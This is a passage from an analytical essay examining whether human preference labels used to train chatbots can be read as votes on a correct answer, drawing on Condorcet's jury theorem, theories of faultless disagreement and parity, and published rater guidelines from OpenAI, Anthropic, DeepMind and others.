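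One answer can also be correctly better than another because of what a community accepts. Suppose a user wants help with a newspaper notice about a neighbour, and one answer calls the neighbour "wheelchair-bound" while the other says "a wheelchair user". Many disabled people object to the first phrase. A rater who has never heard of the objection and picks the first answer as more respectful is mistaken about a custom, much as someone can be mistaken about a dose. However, NVIDIA's raters came from dozens of countries, and a phrase that is ordinary in one may be an insult in another, so "Which answer is less offensive?" has a correct answer only once it is clear who might be offended.

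One answer could also be correctly better than another because most people would favour it. A baker might ask for a slogan that most customers in town will like. A rater who predicts which of two slogans those customers will prefer can be wrong.

Raters can meet this standard by reporting their own taste, without predicting anything. If 55% of customers favour a slogan, a randomly picked customer who reports their own taste has a 0.55 chance of choosing the "correct" one. Competence is then above one half by definition, and Condorcet's theorem applies even if nobody on the panel knows anything about slogans or other customers. The panel is an opinion poll, and its accuracy is limited by how well the raters represent the baker's customers.

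The correct choice between two answers may instead differ from rater to rater. Suppose two answers explain compound interest. One follows £100 through several years in a savings account, and the other gives the formula with a line of explanation. A beginner will probably learn more from the first and an engineer more from the second. Either rater can still misjudge which answer would teach them more, as when a beginner picks the formula because it looks more expert and learns nothing from it.

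Finally, two answers might be identical except that one opens by calling the question wonderful. Both are accurate and inoffensive, and readers learn as much from either. Some raters prefer the cheerful opening and others prefer a neutral tone. It is hard to name a fact that either group has missed, unless the developer has already decided how its model should sound.

### Standards that exist before the vote

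A correctness fact must be independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that the fact doesn't depend on which group votes, how large the group is, any discussion among its members, or how their votes are combined. We can test a proposed standard by imagining changes to these things. If the developer doubles the panel, lets the raters talk for an hour, or requires a two-thirds majority, the safe dose of paracetamol stays the same, and so does the slogan that most of the baker's customers would favour. "Wheelchair-bound" also remains offensive, as long as the raters are only a few of the many people whose attitudes make up the custom.

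The custom counts as independent of the panel even though people made it, perhaps by something like voting. Like the rules of the street basketball game, it was in place before the panel met, and no vote by the panel will change it.

Whether a panel can be mistaken can depend on whether a standard exists before it judges. Suppose a company has no policy on emoji, shows 101 raters pairs of answers with and without them, and adopts whatever the majority picks. The majority's choice sets the policy, so the majority could not have been mistaken about it. If the company asks a new panel a month later which of two answers follows the policy, that panel can be mistaken because the policy already exists.

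Training on comparison labels could unintentionally produce something similar. If raters keep choosing cheerful openings, models will learn to write them, and millions of readers may come to expect them. A later panel could then be right that cheerful openings are customary. The custom would pass the test because it existed before the panel voted, but the panel's agreement with the earlier raters would not be evidence that cheerful openings were better in the first place.

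### Taste and relative truth

When one rater calls the cheerful answer better and another denies it, they seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one person believing something and another believing its negation, with neither at fault. Most of his examples concern taste, where he thinks the idea is most intuitive, but he also lists moral value, probability and whether a belief is justified as candidates. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, discusses a dispute over whether Mozart or Beethoven is the better composer, which looks much like a comparison label.

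A short argument appears to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose the cheerful answer is better. Then the rater who denies it believes something false, and so is at fault. So if neither rater is at fault, the cheerful answer is not better. But then the rater who believes it is better is at fault. Defenders of faultless disagreement have to reject a step, usually the assumption that a belief is at fault whenever things are not as the believer takes them to be.

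Relativists about truth give up that assumption by holding that the truth of some claims depends on a person. Lasersohn, in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005), considers one person who says that roller coasters are fun and another who says that they are not. The second speaker denies exactly what the first asserts, so they contradict each other. But Lasersohn holds that a claim about what is fun is true or false only relative to an individual, much as "It is raining" is true or false only relative to a time, and each speaker's claim can be true relative to that speaker's own context. On the simpler view that "Roller coasters are fun" just means "I enjoy roller coasters", the two speakers would not be contradicting each other.

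The philosopher John MacFarlane holds that a claim's truth depends on who assesses it, who may not be the person who made it. Suppose a rater praised a chatbot's jokes last year and now finds the same jokes tiresome. On MacFarlane's view, the rater should now treat last year's verdict as false and take it back, even though the rater did nothing wrong in giving it. A developer that stores old labels would then have to ask whose tastes the labels are meant to be true for, and at what date.

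If relativism is right about tone, a rater who calls the cheerful answer better makes a claim that can be true or false, but Condorcet's theorem still doesn't apply, because no single option is correct for the whole panel. The labels also stop being evidence for other raters. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that faultless disagreement, as relativists understand it, never rationally requires either side to revise a belief. Kornhauser and Sager hold that people who make judgments have a reason to check them when others disagree. By that test, the raters' verdicts behave like preferences. If 60 raters enjoy a cheerful opening, the other 40 have no reason to think they have overlooked something.

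However, a disagreement can seem faultless without truth being relative. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) argues that in at least some of these cases one person does believe something false, and is faultless only in having formed the belief properly. A careful doctor with misleading evidence can be wrong in the same blameless way. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) also argues that faultless disagreements about taste are compatible with a realist account of what the words mean. If either is right, there could be a fact about which opening is better, even though the people who got it wrong were not at fault. A panel might then be able to find that fact, but we couldn't tell from a 60 to 40 split whether it had.

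Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, suggests another way to do without relative truth. People who argue about whether something is tasty may be negotiating how to use the word, or telling each other which standards apply in the conversation. Raters who work alone have no one to negotiate with, but their clicks could still be proposals to the developer about how its model should sound. A majority of such proposals would create a standard, as the first vote on emoji did, rather than reveal an existing one.

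The words "more accurate" and "nicer" don't reliably separate factual rating tasks from matters of taste. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues against the assumption that faultless disagreement requires a special kind of predicate. For example, two raters might disagree about which of two caricatures of a politician is more accurate without either being wrong. And tasters who have to say which of two soups is nicer can be wrong if their job is to predict what children will eat.

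### Answers on a par

Sometimes neither answer is better, but the two aren't equally good either. Suppose a student asks why the western Roman Empire fell. One answer tells a vivid story, and the other compares historians' main theories. Each has strengths the other lacks, and a rater who knows the subject well may be unwilling to call either better overall.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such items "on a par". Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, explains her argument using Mozart and Michelangelo. We might deny that either was the better artist. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better Mozart would be better than Michelangelo, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But a slightly better Mozart need not be better than Michelangelo, so the two were not equal. Similarly, removing a clumsy sentence from the story about Rome improves it, but the new version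 may still be no better than the survey of theories.

Rabinowicz builds on the philosopher Joshua Gert's proposal to define relations of value by the preferences that a rational person familiar with both items may have.

- *x* is better than *y* if rationality requires preferring *x* to *y*.
- *x* and *y* are equally good if rationality requires indifference between them.
- *x* and *y* are on a par if it is permissible to prefer *x* and also permissible to prefer *y*.
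- *x* and *y* are incomparable if it is not permissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent.

These preferences always compare the items in some respect. A hotel manager who takes in a family with nowhere to sleep may think that the presidential suite is better accommodation than an ordinary room, but that the room would shelter the family just as well. Likewise, the survey of theories might be better than the story as preparation for an exam, but only on a par with it as an introduction to the subject.

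If the answers about Rome are on a par, the wording of the button affects whether raters are correct. A rater who presses "I prefer this one" under the story has a permissible preference and reports it correctly, and so does a colleague who prefers the survey. But if they press "This one is better", both are wrong, because neither answer is better. Rabinowicz makes this objection to a model of Chang's, which treats opposite evaluations of two items on a par as equally legitimate. Under relativism about taste, by contrast, both raters could be saying something true.

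A forced choice between answers on a par therefore can't record which one is better. For raters who have a preference, it records which of two permissible preferences they have. Other raters may have no preference. Rabinowicz describes people who see reasons on each side and can't, or won't, balance them. If they have to choose, they do so without resolving the conflict, and their labels look exactly like everyone else's. If the story wins by 60 votes to 40, the developer has learned something about these raters, but hiring another thousand would not reveal a better answer.

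An even split is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the answers are equally good or that they are on a par. Chang's argument suggests that the developer could help distinguish these cases by slightly improving the story and collecting the labels again. If the answers were equally good, competent raters who noticed the improvement should now mostly choose the story. If they were on a par, many raters who preferred the survey would still choose it, and the split should hardly change.

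Parity could also make conscientious raters look careless. Suppose a rater prefers the improved story to the original but has no settled preference between either version and the survey. The rater might choose the survey over the improved story and later choose the original story over the survey. Together with the preference for the improved story, these choices form a circle, which a quality check for inconsistent rankings would flag. Rabinowicz describes a similar series of exchanges, though he adds that a change of mind or irrational preferences could produce the same pattern.

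### A correct answer for each rater

Beginners and engineers are better served by different explanations of compound interest, so this case doesn't depend on any theory of relative truth. It resembles an election in which each voter tries to pick the candidate who will do most for that voter. *What Should the Voter Know?* (Baurmann and Brennan, 2009) describes and challenges Alvin Goldman's view that voters most need to know which candidate would best achieve the voters' own ends. Nicholas Miller (1986) and later Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016) used a similar idea to construct jury theorems in which the correct vote can differ between voters.

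In the simplest version, the right result for the group is the option that is correct for most of its members. Suppose a share *q* of raters is better served by answer A and the rest are better served by answer B. Raters whom A serves better recognise this with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and those whom B serves better recognise it with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. Answer A receives correct votes from the first group and mistaken votes from the second, so its expected share of the vote is

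*q* · *p*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>).

If both groups have the same probability *p* of judging correctly, this equals ½ + ½(2*q* − 1)(2*p* − 1). The second term is positive whenever *q* and *p* are both above one half. The answer that serves most raters should then win more than half the votes, even if raters consider only what is good for themselves. By the law of large numbers, that answer is almost certain to win in a large enough panel.

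But the panel may have to be very large. If A serves 60% of raters better and everyone has a competence of 0.6, A can expect 60% of the votes from those raters and 40% from the rest, which is only 52% overall. With 101 raters drawn at random, A wins about 66% of the time, and with 1,001 about 90%. In the ordinary theorem, the same competence gave a panel of 101 a 98% chance of being right.

Unequal competence among raters can even make the answer that serves most of them lose. Suppose A is the worked example about the savings account and B is the formula. Sixty percent of raters are beginners who would learn more from A, but many are impressed by the formula and only 60% choose A. The other 40% of raters know some algebra, would learn more from B, and choose it 90% of the time. A's share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so it loses even though most raters would learn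 more from it.

| Better served by A (*q*) | Competence of those raters (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Competence of the others (*p*<sub>B</sub>) | Expected vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |

In the bottom row, every rater is more likely than not to choose the answer that is best for them, and the average competence is 0.72. Condorcet's original theorem, with one correct option for everybody, still holds in large groups whose members differ in competence, as long as their average is above one half. Schamberger, citing List and Spiekermann, notes that the rater-specific version also requires voters better served by A to be about as likely to recognise this as voters better served by B are to recognise that B serves them better.

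The formula shows how rough the match can be. A gets more than half the votes only if *q*(*p*<sub>A</sub> − ½) is greater than (1 − *q*)(*p*<sub>B</sub> − ½). In other words, the size of A's group times its advantage over a coin toss must exceed the same product for B's group. The product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the beginners and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the algebraists. The beginners would need a competence of at least 0.77 for the panel to choose the explanation that suits most of its members. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that raters will choose the most instructive answer, since the people who most need a simple explanation may also be the worst at recognizing one.

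The theorem does track a kind of truth, which is what answer is better for most of the people voting, but that truth changes with the panel. If the savings account serves two of three raters better, it is the correct result, but if two algebraists join them, the formula becomes the correct result. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the collective standard in such theorems a moving target. By contrast, adding raters to a panel on paracetamol can't change the safe dose. The majority's choice of the formula may correctly reflect which answer is better for them, but it doesn't make the formula a more accurate account of compound interest. Nor does it show which explanation would suit most of the chatbot's users, unless the panel has the same proportion of beginners as the users do.

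When everyone's interests coincide, the two theorems agree. An answer that warns about ibuprofen is better for every patient who takes warfarin, so *q* is 1 and the vote for that answer is *p*<sub>A</sub>, as in Condorcet's version. Now suppose that relativism is correct about tone and that raters know their own tastes perfectly. Then *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are both 1, and the vote for the cheerful answer equals *q*, the share of raters for whom it is better.

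Counting raters also ignores how much is at stake for each of them. Suppose 95 raters out of 100 are slightly better off with a short recipe that omits a nut warning, because it is quicker to read, and the other five are allergic to nuts. The short recipe is the correct choice for most of the panel, but few people would call it the better answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that adds up how good each option is for each person. If the short recipe is worth 1 point to each of the 95 and −100 points to each of the other five, its total is 95 − 500 = −405, so the longer recipe is better. A rater's click on the preferred recipe doesn't show how many points were at stake.

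### Schamberger's dilemma

Many comparisons involve questions of value that neither pharmacology nor a rater's own interests will settle. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her dying father his prognosis. One answer urges her to tell him, and the other advises her to let the family decide. Goodin and Spiekermann faced this sort of question in politics and suggested three accounts of what could make a decision correct, any of which they think would make Condorcet's theorem relevant. (They also considered restricting the theorem to questions of fact, but doubted that one can separate these cleanly from questions of value in practice.)

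According to moral realism, there are facts about what is morally valuable, and a decision is correct if it fits them. According to conventionalism, a community constructs its own moral norms, and the correct decision is the one its current norms recommend. According to majoritarianism, people in a community have different values, and the correct decision is the one that is right from the larger group's point of view. On all three accounts, there is a fact about which decision is correct, and the vote could get it wrong.

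Schamberger argues that none of the three supports the claim that democracies usually decide correctly. If realism is true, moral facts don't vary by year or country. Legislatures that met the conditions of Condorcet's theorem would nearly always find them, so they should reach very similar decisions. But some have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused to. So if realism is true, either legislators are on average no better than chance at identifying the correct option, or some other condition of the theorem fails.

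One reply is that the correct policy may depend on a country's circumstances. Schamberger accepts this up to a point but doubts it explains most of the variation. He imagines the members of the British parliament and the US Congress swapping places permanently and getting to know their new countries well. He expects the British politicians would still spend more on health care and education, cut the military budget and shorten prison sentences, so the difference must lie largely in the politicians. Another reply is that democracies are young and will converge as they mature. Schamberger sees little sign of this in economic and social policy, and argues that convergence would not prove the shared policies correct. Many Western states have recently moved towards protectionism and tighter limits on asylum, and he doubts they were right to.

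If conventionalism or majoritarianism is true, competence is less of a problem, because legislators discuss their society's norms all the time and can learn what most people want from opinion polls. But many of them vote by their conscience, for what they take to be the national interest, or with their party, rather than trying to follow social norms or majority opinion. This is a version of what the philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls the mixed-motivation problem. Schamberger concludes that on these accounts we can't expect legislators to be both competent and sincere.

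The objection to realism applies to only some of the raters' judgments. It does not work against labels about doses, because nobody doubts that there is a fact about the dose, and if two panels disagree, one of them needs to check. It is more troubling for the answers about the dying father. If panels in Stockholm and Seoul favoured different answers, a realist would have to say that one panel was wrong or that the right advice depends on the family's circumstances.

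Developers can easily carry out Schamberger's exchange of politicians with raters, which legislatures can't do with their members. A developer could give both panels the same pair of answers and the same details about the woman, her father and the customs of their country. If the panels then agreed, their earlier disagreement probably came from different assumptions about the family. If they still disagreed, the difference would lie in the raters, and at least one panel would be failing to track any moral fact that holds for everybody. Agreement would also need careful interpretation, since raters who have studied the same guidelines may agree because of them.

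Conventionalism and majoritarianism face nearly the reverse of the difficulty Schamberger finds in legislatures. A developer can tell raters to judge by the norms of the woman's community, and although raters may ignore the instruction, they have no party or constituents to pull them in another direction. But raters are less likely than legislators to know the relevant norms. A legislator lives in the society whose norms are in question and has polls to consult, whereas a rater may know very little about what families in another country tell the dying. A rater who assumed that the customs at home apply everywhere could easily do worse than chance, and a panel of raters who all assumed this would make the same mistakes.

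Schamberger also objects that these two accounts leave little room to criticise a decision once it matches the local norms or the majority's view. If most people in a country disapprove of same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to regard a ban there as correct. A developer that defined the better answer this way would have to prefer a reply that tells a gay user to be ashamed of his relationship, wherever most people would agree with it. The developer could fault a reply for misdescribing local attitudes but not for endorsing them. The problem is much less serious when the user wants to know about the attitudes themselves, such as whether a phrase will offend the neighbours.

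## Which question raters take themselves to be answering

What makes a label correct depends largely on what the developer tells raters to compare. Suppose a rater knows that the polished answer about warfarin contains a false assurance, but thinks it explains the drugs better than the blunt answer does. The rater should choose the blunt answer if asked which is safer, and the polished one if asked which explains the drugs better. Both labels would be correct, even though they are opposites and the rater's beliefs and tastes are the same.

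Raters given the same instructions can also think they are answering different questions. To read a set of labels as votes, we need to know what the developer asked and what the raters took it to mean. Several developers have published their guidelines, so we can often look up what they asked, but it is much harder to find out how the raters understood it.

### Rater guidelines since 2022

The best-known early guidelines come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then converted each ranking into pairs. The contractors had to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as more important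 in most tasks during the final evaluations.

A rater who found the polished answer about warfarin more helpful but less truthful should therefore have picked it during training and rejected it in the final evaluation. The evaluation guidelines did let raters prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one, but not in high-stakes fields such as medical advice. Raters could disagree even under the training instruction, because one may think that a false assurance can't help a patient who relies on it, while another judges helpfulness and truthfulness separately.

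The evaluation guidelines also combined several questions. If two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm the user, and a rater can be wrong about that. In borderline cases they had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", and an answer to that is close to "I prefer this one". The finished rankings contain both predictions of harm and reports of preference, without recording which is which.

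*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of comparison collected at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the helpfulness comparisons, raters asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmfulness comparisons, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful response. The two screens looked almost alike, but raters were approving of the response they chose on one and disapproving of it on the other. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, so anyone who pooled them without knowing which question raters had been asked would get meaningless results.

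Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In its longer instructions, it told them to consider whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to "help me", and added that someone with a personal problem may need empathy while someone with a practical question may just want a concise reply. Since the raters were judging replies to their own messages, the correct choice could depend on who was asking. But Anthropic also told them to check facts and never to reward a falsehood, a standard that is the same for everyone. The team did not expect raters to check much, and found that they often preferred responses with broken web links.

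DeepMind separated its questions more carefully when it built the chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes one task in which raters picked the best of several responses. In another, raters saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained one reward model on the raters' choices and another on their judgments about whether Sparrow broke a rule.

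A verdict about whether a conversation broke a rule can be mistaken, because the rule exists before anyone judges the conversation, but it may be hard to tell whether a particular verdict is mistaken. In one conversation, Sparrow listed the symptoms of an eye infection. When the participant then mentioned a red, watering eye, Sparrow replied that it was not a doctor and that the user should consult one. The participant rated the conversation as probably breaking a rule. Whether that rating was wrong depends on where general information ends and medical advice begins, and DeepMind was the final authority on what its rules meant.

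Small differences in wording can also turn a question about the answer into a question about the rater. Before choosing the best response, Sparrow's raters had to judge whether the quoted evidence supported each one. DeepMind explained that supporting evidence "convinces you that the answer is correct". A gullible rater could truthfully report being convinced by a quotation that doesn't support the answer.

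More recent guidelines differ just as much. In *Aya Model* (2024), raters evaluating a multilingual language model chose which of two answers followed a set of guidelines more closely, and could also mark both as good or both as bad. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers told raters recruited online to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". One rater might take this as a reason to reward neat headings, and another as a warning not to be impressed by them.

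Raters' written reasons offer some evidence of which question they thought they were answering. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons in NVIDIA's 2025 dataset for keywords, counting "accurate", for example, as a sign that the rater had considered correctness. They point out that this misses many cases. The guidelines also affect which criteria raters mention. NVIDIA had limited raters to one or two sentences, and their reasons averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier dataset without that limit. Raters mentioned every criterion less often in the shorter reasons. A rater who wrote only that an answer was clearer may also have checked its facts but had no room to say so.

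### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that developers need to decide what raters' judgments are for before they can choose raters, write instructions, check the labels or pool them. He describes three possible roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension model, a rater should choose as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also preferred applicants for the rating work who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

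When raters provide evidence, designers who disagree with them have some reason to change their minds. Coyne distinguishes evidence about matters of fact, such as whether a drug dose is right, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Raters usually need expertise or first-hand knowledge to provide the first kind. The second kind can come from someone who knows the community well or from a representative sample of its members.

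When raters have authority, their decisions give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but a panel might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions. One could object that raters can't have authority over the company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the governments themselves.

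The roles call for different ways of collecting and combining labels.

| Role | Whom to choose | Typical wording | How to check labels | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels, or raters with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare raters with one another | A majority verdict can be justified |
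| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

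Labels from raters who give evidence about facts are the clearest candidates for votes on what is true. Labels about a community can also be votes on what is true, if each rater tries to say what the community thinks instead of reporting a personal attitude as they would in an opinion poll.

Raters in the extension role can also be right or wrong, because the designers' views exist before the raters label anything. A large and competent panel might reliably discover what OpenAI's researchers would have chosen, but that is a fact about the researchers. If the researchers were confused about warfarin, more competent raters would reproduce that confusion more accurately. A panel with authority, like the one that set a company's policy on emoji, creates the standard itself, so there is no earlier standard for it to get wrong.

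Raters can serve as both evidence and authority. Coyne sees no contradiction in following a panel both because it is probably right and because it represents the public, and he cites Estlund's comparison with juries. Extension and authority can't be combined, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want raters to find out the facts. In that case, the designers should choose raters for their knowledge, as they would if they were collecting evidence.

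Coyne would give raters different roles for different questions. Raters who check a medication dose should provide evidence about facts, and raters who judge offensiveness should provide evidence about a community. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is mostly for its designers to decide, so raters should extend the designers' views. He would give raters authority over whether a chatbot should tell users who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, because whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy is a question of democratic legitimacy. There is a fact about who won, but a rater who knows it may still prefer the refusal.

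Instructions don't always make clear which role they assign to raters. Coyne classes both Anthropic's data and Sparrow's rule questions as evidence, but either classification could be disputed. Anthropic hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but it also let each rater decide what "helpful" meant. If raters settled on different meanings, they were not all providing evidence about the same thing. In Sparrow's case, asking whether a reply breaks DeepMind's rule on financial advice is very close to asking whether it fits company policy, which is Coyne's own example of a question that suggests extension.

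### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne names three things that can go wrong when developers mix up the roles. One is self-defeat, where one part of the process undermines another. For example, a developer that wants to learn a community's standards should not dismiss raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds a minor instance at Anthropic, which wanted raters' own judgments but ran a chat channel where raters discussed hard cases with its researchers. He grants that this may have been necessary in practice. These discussions also weaken the argument for treating the labels as independent votes.

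Vague instructions cause a form of self-defeat called fragmentation. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks raters could not tell from this whether to apply the company's policy, the community's standards or their own view of what the words mean. The labels would then mix answers to these three different questions.

He suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's raters and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when chance would produce 50%. Suppose they were all answering the same question independently, each with a 75.5% chance of being right. Two people would both be right 57% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so they would agree 63% of the time. Now suppose nobody made mistakes, but a rater and a researcher had the same question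 in mind for only 26% of the comparisons, and questions with unrelated answers for the rest. They would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 26% plus 37%, or 63% again. Pooling more labels would correct errors in the first case. In the second there are no errors to correct, and a larger panel would only give a more precise measure of the split in votes that the mixture of questions produces.

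Agreement can also fall because the comparisons are harder. Bai and colleagues tried having raters review one another's conversations, and raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer that dismissed raters for low agreement scores might lose some of its best ones.

Misattribution occurs when a company publicly misdescribes the role its raters play. For example, a company might say it defers to doctors on medical questions but drop any doctor who disagrees with its staff. If its chatbot then gives harmful advice, the doctors will seem to share the blame for decisions the company never really let them make. Coyne considers this failure particularly serious because it can hide who is responsible. It also misleads anyone who uses the labels as evidence, since what looks like the independent opinion of many doctors may be the opinion of a few employees.

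### Wolff's mixed-motivation problem

When raters answer different questions, the majority can choose an answer that would have lost if everyone had answered any one of those questions. Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 how this can happen in an election, and Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* gives his figures. Option A is in the interests of 40% of voters, and option B is in the interests of the other 60%. In each group, 80% believe that B is better for the common good, and 20% believe that A is. The first group votes for its own interests, and the second votes for what it believes to be the common good. A gets the first group's 40% and a fifth of the second group's 60%, or another 12%. It wins with 52%, although it would have received only 40% if everyone had voted for their own interests and 20% if everyone had voted for the common good.

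The same thing can happen with 100 raters and the two answers about warfarin. Forty raters choose the polished answer because they like it more. The other 60 like the blunt answer more, but they take the question to be about accuracy, and a fifth of them wrongly think the polished answer is more accurate. A fifth of the first 40 think so too, but this doesn't affect their votes.

| | Think the blunt answer is more accurate | Think the polished answer is more accurate |
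|---|---|---|
| Like the polished answer more and vote by taste | 32 votes for polished | 8 votes for polished |
| Like the blunt answer more and vote on accuracy | 48 votes for blunt | 12 votes for polished |

The polished answer wins 52 to 48. If all 100 raters had voted by taste, the blunt answer would have won 60 to 40, and if all had voted on accuracy, it would have won 80 to 20. The result therefore doesn't show which answer most raters like more or which one most think is more accurate. Only 8 of the 52 who chose the polished answer both like it more and think it more accurate, while all 48 who chose the blunt answer favor it on both counts.

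Condorcet's theorem doesn't help here. Although 80 of the raters correctly believe that the blunt answer is more accurate, 32 of them click on the polished one. They think the developer asked which answer they like, so they aren't being dishonest. Only 48% of all the clicks are on the blunt answer, so a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to choose the polished answer. If the developer drew 1,001 raters at random from a population with these proportions, the polished answer would win about 90% of the time.

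Suppose a share *t* of the panel chooses the less accurate answer because they like it, and everyone else judges accuracy with competence *p*. The accurate answer's expected share of the vote is (1 − *t*)*p*, which is a majority only if *p* is greater than 1/(2(1 − *t*)). In Condorcet's theorem, any competence above 0.5 is enough. Here, the raters who judge accuracy need a competence above 0.625 if a fifth of the panel votes for the answer they like, and above 0.83 if two fifths do. The raters in the example have only 0.8. Once half the panel votes this way, the accurate answer can't win a majority even if the others never make a mistake.

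Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, objects that Wolff blames mixed motives for a problem that mistaken beliefs cause. If all voters vote in their own interests, but a fifth of those who would gain from B wrongly think they would gain from A, then A again wins with 52%, this time without any mixture of motives. She also argues that mixed motives are harmless if nobody is mistaken. The common good, understood as whatever is in the interests of most voters, then wins if everyone votes in their own interests. If some voters switch to voting for the common good, their votes either stay the same or add to the winner's lead.

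She is right about Wolff's example. If none of the 60 raters who judged accuracy had made a mistake, the polished answer would have received only 40 votes. But her argument depends on defining the common good by the interests of the majority, and accuracy doesn't depend on what most raters like. With raters, mixed motives alone can make the less accurate answer win. Suppose all 100 raters know that the blunt answer is more accurate, but 60 like the polished answer more and vote by taste, while the other 40 vote on accuracy. The polished answer wins 60 to 40, even though nobody has a false belief about either answer.

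Ottonelli (2025) argues in *A defence of mixed motivations in democratic elections* that elections often do better when voters have different kinds of motive, because the mixture makes them epistemically more efficient, fairer and better for collective autonomy. Fairness and autonomy matter less for contractors who compare chatbot answers, but a mixture could sometimes make a panel more accurate. Suppose only 40% of raters would choose the accurate answer if they all judged accuracy. Now suppose half of them vote by taste instead, and 70% of that half prefer the accurate answer because it is short. The accurate answer then wins with 55% of the vote, 35% from those voting by taste and 20% from the rest. A developer could rely on this only if they already knew that the short answer was the accurate one.

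### Changing the wording

The obvious remedy is to tell raters more clearly what to judge. But when Ouyang and colleagues surveyed OpenAI's raters, all 19 who replied already agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. This seems to count against Coyne's view that the instructions would leave raters confused, but it doesn't rule out fragmentation. In the warfarin example, all 100 raters could find their instructions clear, and 40 of them would still be answering a different question from the other 60.

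More detailed instructions don't necessarily get raters to answer the same question. OpenAI's rule about trade-offs applied when one answer was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", but raters can disagree about what counts as much or slightly. An error about a drug's history might seem slight to one rater and serious to another. An instruction to compare only accuracy avoids this trade-off, and Coyne recommends judging different qualities separately for related reasons.

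Changing the question can change raters' choices, but not always in the way a developer intends. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple computer game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned that a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because the researchers knew the scoring, they could calculate which path was better by each of two standards: how many points the vehicle gains along the path, and how close its moves come to the best ones available. These standards can conflict, just as buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even when the ticket wins.

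The researchers randomly assigned nine participants to each of three questions. One group chose the path they preferred, another the path with "better immediate outcomes", and the third the path that reflected "better decision-making". The question about outcomes moved choices towards the points standard by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decisions moved choices in the intended direction, but the shift could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that participants asked only which path they preferred already tended to favour the one with better decisions. If so, they were judging the paths by a standard even though they were asked for a preference.

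In a second version of the game, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, and ten people answered each question. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping participants would consider where the vehicle was likely to end up as well as the points it collected. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it unintentionally moved choices significantly towards the standard of good decisions.

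Training worked better than rewording. Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the standards, practised with feedback, and then followed it much more closely than an untrained group, whichever standard they had learned. The researchers also taught other participants a standard in one game and tested them in another. Those who had learned to count points kept doing so, but those who had learned to judge decisions did no better than the untrained group, possibly because they were tired.

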